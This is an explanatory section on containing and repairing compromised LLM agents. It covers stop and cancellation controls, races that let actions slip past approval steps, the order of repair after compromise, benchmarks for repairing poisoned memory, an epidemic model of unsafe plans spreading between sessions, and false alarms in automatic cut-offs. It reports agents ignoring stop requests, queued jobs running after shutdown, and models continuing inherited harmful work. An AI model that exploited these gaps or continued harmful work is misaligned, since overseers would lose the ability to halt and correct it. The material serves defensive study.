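An agent can often ignore an instruction to stop, and only killing its process forces it to. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common agent software and finds that stopping work already under way mostly depends on the agent's cooperation. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, the receiving agent tries to cancel a task when asked but doesn't guarantee success.

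Shutting down an agent and revoking its token may not stop jobs it has already queued. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which the operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end, but the queued job still runs. If a compromised payments agent had scheduled refunds for midnight, the company could shut it down at 6 p.m. and still lose the money.

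Approval steps can fail in a similar way. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports tests of several agent frameworks in which all four designs with an approval step let actions through. When an agent requested several actions together and one of them caused a pause, another could finish before even a fast reviewer could answer.

The service that carries out an action therefore has to refuse work under the old authority. Zhu and Wang tested this in a small simulation with a delayed action. The action went through in two runs that only cancelled the task, and in one that retired the authority centrally without telling the receiving service to refuse it. It did not go through in either run where the service also refused the old authority. No outside services took part, so the test shows how the mechanism works but not how often real providers support it. If a provider can't confirm that nothing is pending,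 Zhu and Wang's protocol reports the result as unknown, and the company should keep watching for late actions.

### The order of repair

Satoshi Matsuoka gives the most complete recovery advice in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The paper considers a hypothetical compromise of many agents at once, which Matsuoka calls "Order 66" after an event in *Star Wars*, but most of the advice also suits a single agent. For the inbox agent, the company would take these steps:

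1. It stops the agent, blocks outgoing email and makes the shared notes read-only. These measures work even if nobody yet knows the cause.
2. It revokes the agent's credentials and any others the agent could read. These may include passwords in customers' emails, much as the Salesloft Drift attacker found keys in support cases.
3. It freezes the agent's memory entries, so that no agent can use them but investigators can. It also saves the logs and records the exact versions of the model, instructions, add-ons and settings.
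4. It uses provenance records to trace what other agents derived from those entries, including summaries, search indexes, refunds and changes to customer records.
5. It rebuilds the agent's environment from protected copies. It reinstalls add-ons at known versions, checks everything that runs at start-up, and reconstructs memory from entries with a known origin.
6. It checks that other agents and backups won't bring the fault back. After issuing new credentials and testing the rebuilt agent, it restores access gradually, perhaps letting the agent read email for a day before it can send any.

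The order matters because tracing can take hours, and an attacker with a working credential could do more damage in that time. Deleting a bad entry before tracing it can also destroy the link to its copies.

Replacing the model would not remove a fault stored elsewhere. Matsuoka cites malware from May 2026 that spread through about 323 software packages and added itself to the start-up settings of coding agents, so it ran again whenever the agent started. Leftover secrets are just as dangerous. OpenAI found that agents had regained control of its rebuilt package store by using them.

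A backup is safe only if it predates the compromise, which may have happened long before it was detected. If a false refund rule was in the notes for ten days, the last ten nightly backups may contain it. Matsuoka recommends keeping backup accounts out of ordinary agents' reach and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration. Matsuoka based this advice on analysis of known attacks and incidents and did not test the full procedure.

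### How well memory repair works

Agents that repair their own poisoned memory often lose good entries in the process. *MemSecBench* asked agents to repair their memory in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, without telling them which entry was bad. Among the cases with poisoned memory, agents removed or neutralised the bad entry 86.3% of the time, kept all the required good entries 62.5% of the time, and did both 56.1% of the time. The lowest and highest rates for doing both, 21% and 93%, came from the same memory system with different agent software and models, so a company has to test repair on the combination it uses.

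Records of where entries came from seem to help more than inspecting their content. In a test reported in *memorywire* (2026), researchers put 30 harmful entries of five kinds into a memory store and compared seven repair procedures. They scored each one as

score = H(share of harmful entries removed, share of useful entries kept) × resistance to the harm returning,

where H is the harmonic mean. Wiping the whole memory scores zero, and so does leaving it alone. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. The detectors looked for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, but the harmful entries were plausible false statements.

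A score of 0.64 still leaves a lot of damage. A procedure would get that score if it permanently removed 90% of the harmful entries but kept only half of the useful ones. At the imaginary company, deleting notes by source would also remove the ones on genuine claims, so the company should first limit the deletion to the affected tickets and the period of the compromise.

Targeted removal also works only while bad memory entries are fairly rare. *MemAudit* (2026) looks for suspicious entries after an attack and removes them. On question-answering tasks, this cut attack success to zero with all three models when up to 20% of the memory was poisoned. At higher shares, the bad entries began to support each other and no longer stood out, so restoring an older copy of the memory may be better.

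Neither method can repair a copy that nobody has found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says more generally that a rollback is only as complete as the list of things derived from the original fault. A company that has removed every known copy may still have missed some, so it should keep testing for the bad behaviour afterwards.

### Cutting off agents faster than they spread

The exposure window also affects how many other agents a compromise reaches. Wu and colleagues model this spread as an epidemic among sessions, each of which is one agent working on one task. A session starts susceptible, becomes exposed when it reads an unsafe plan, and becomes infected when it adopts the plan. It recovers when it corrects itself or when somebody isolates or resets it.

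The first infection may need no attacker. If a healthy session goes wrong with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one failure in M independent decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

With p at 1 in 100,000, that chance reaches about 86% after 200,000 decisions. A large group of agents can therefore expect an occasional failure even if each agent is very reliable, and what happens next depends on how far the failure spreads. In the simplest version of the model, each infected session infects an average of

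R₀ = λq/γ

others, where λ is the rate at which it passes its plan to other sessions, q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan, and γ is the rate of recovery or isolation. The average infected session stays active for a time of 1/γ.

Suppose an infected session contacts four others an hour and each adopts the plan with probability 0.3. If the company takes two hours to isolate a session, R₀ is 4 × 0.3 × 2 = 2.4, and the outbreak can grow. If it takes half an hour, R₀ is 0.6, and the outbreak tends to die out after infecting an average of 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 sessions, including the first. Faster isolation can therefore stop an outbreak even if the agents are no better at resisting it.

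Wu and colleagues found that models often continued unsafe work already in progress. They also gave each of the four main models the same harmful goal as a direct request. Each model caused harm more often, by 5 to 45 percentage points, when it inherited the unfinished work than when it was asked directly. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, caused harm in 40% of cases after a direct request and in 85% after inheriting the work. Wu and colleagues did not measure λ, γ or a recovery rate.

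This matters for repair because a company may want to start a fresh agent and have it continue from the old agent's history. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues gave two of the models only part of the history. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs where that part ended with a complete request for an action, and in none of the other 38 runs. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a replacement agent should start from the original task and receive no pending actions.

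This test also provides the closest thing to a measurement of recovery. GLM-5.3 Flash completed the task safely in 14 of its 60 runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm but never completed the task. It timed out in 22 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38. A company that counted only harmful actions would have mistaken these results for recovery.

Until there is better evidence that models correct themselves, companies should rely on outside controls to end an infection. Wu and colleagues recommend suspending a suspect session's outgoing messages, revoking its permission for pending actions, and isolating or resetting it. They also recommend keeping control of these measures outside the agent, but they did not test the measures.

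### False alarms and deliberate shutdowns

Automatic cut-offs can stop useful work when an alarm is false, and an attacker may set them off on purpose. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, stops a whole mission after three automatic freezes within 20 minutes. An attacker could therefore shut down a mission by causing a few harmless-looking anomalies at the right intervals.

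*AgentCity* has two safeguards against deliberate shutdowns of a mission. An agent with a good record can be frozen five times before the mission stops, and a person can mark a freeze as a false alarm so that it no longer counts. The higher limit makes deliberate shutdowns harder, but it also gives more leeway to an attacker who takes over a trusted agent.

Reducing an agent's permissions first is better than stopping it immediately. In the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a monitor can first mark an agent as under review. A separate coordinator then compares the alarm with other evidence and decides whether to clear, restrict or quarantine the agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) treats quarantine as protection rather than punishment, so a faulty agent can return to full work after repair.

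False alarms can be common enough to make this worthwhile. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) tests a system that restricts a suspect tool and the tools connected with it. At one setting, 31.7% of the connected tools it restricted showed no observable fault at the time. Stronger penalties lowered that share to 19.5–25.2% but restricted more tools per event. The mistakes did limited damage because a restricted tool kept its read access and returned to full operation the next time it passed a check.

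Read access can also be harmful, though. A compromised records agent that can no longer edit entries can still read the customer list, so the company should first remove whichever permission could do the most damage. *Airlock* is even more selective and blocks only commands that depend on suspect output. This preserves more useful work but can miss a harmful command if the system has lost track of where the command's information came from.

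Whether to restrict or stop an agent depends on what share of alarms are genuine. Suppose a full stop costs the imaginary company $200 in delayed work per alarm, and a restriction costs $20. When an alarm is genuine, the company loses another $500 if it stopped the agent at once, or $1,500 if it only restricted the agent until a person confirmed the problem. With 100 alarms a year, two of them genuine, stopping every time costs $21,000 and restricting first costs $5,000. With these costs, stopping at once is cheaper only if more than 18% of alarms are genuine.

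When an alarm involves the inbox agent, the company could freeze the ticket that caused it and hold any related refund, while the agent continues with other customers in separate sessions. An attacker who sets off the alarm on purpose would then mostly delay his own ticket. The company should be stricter when an alarm involves the supervisor or the payments agent, stopping new payments first and investigating afterwards, because even a few minutes of false refunds may cost more than an afternoon's delay.
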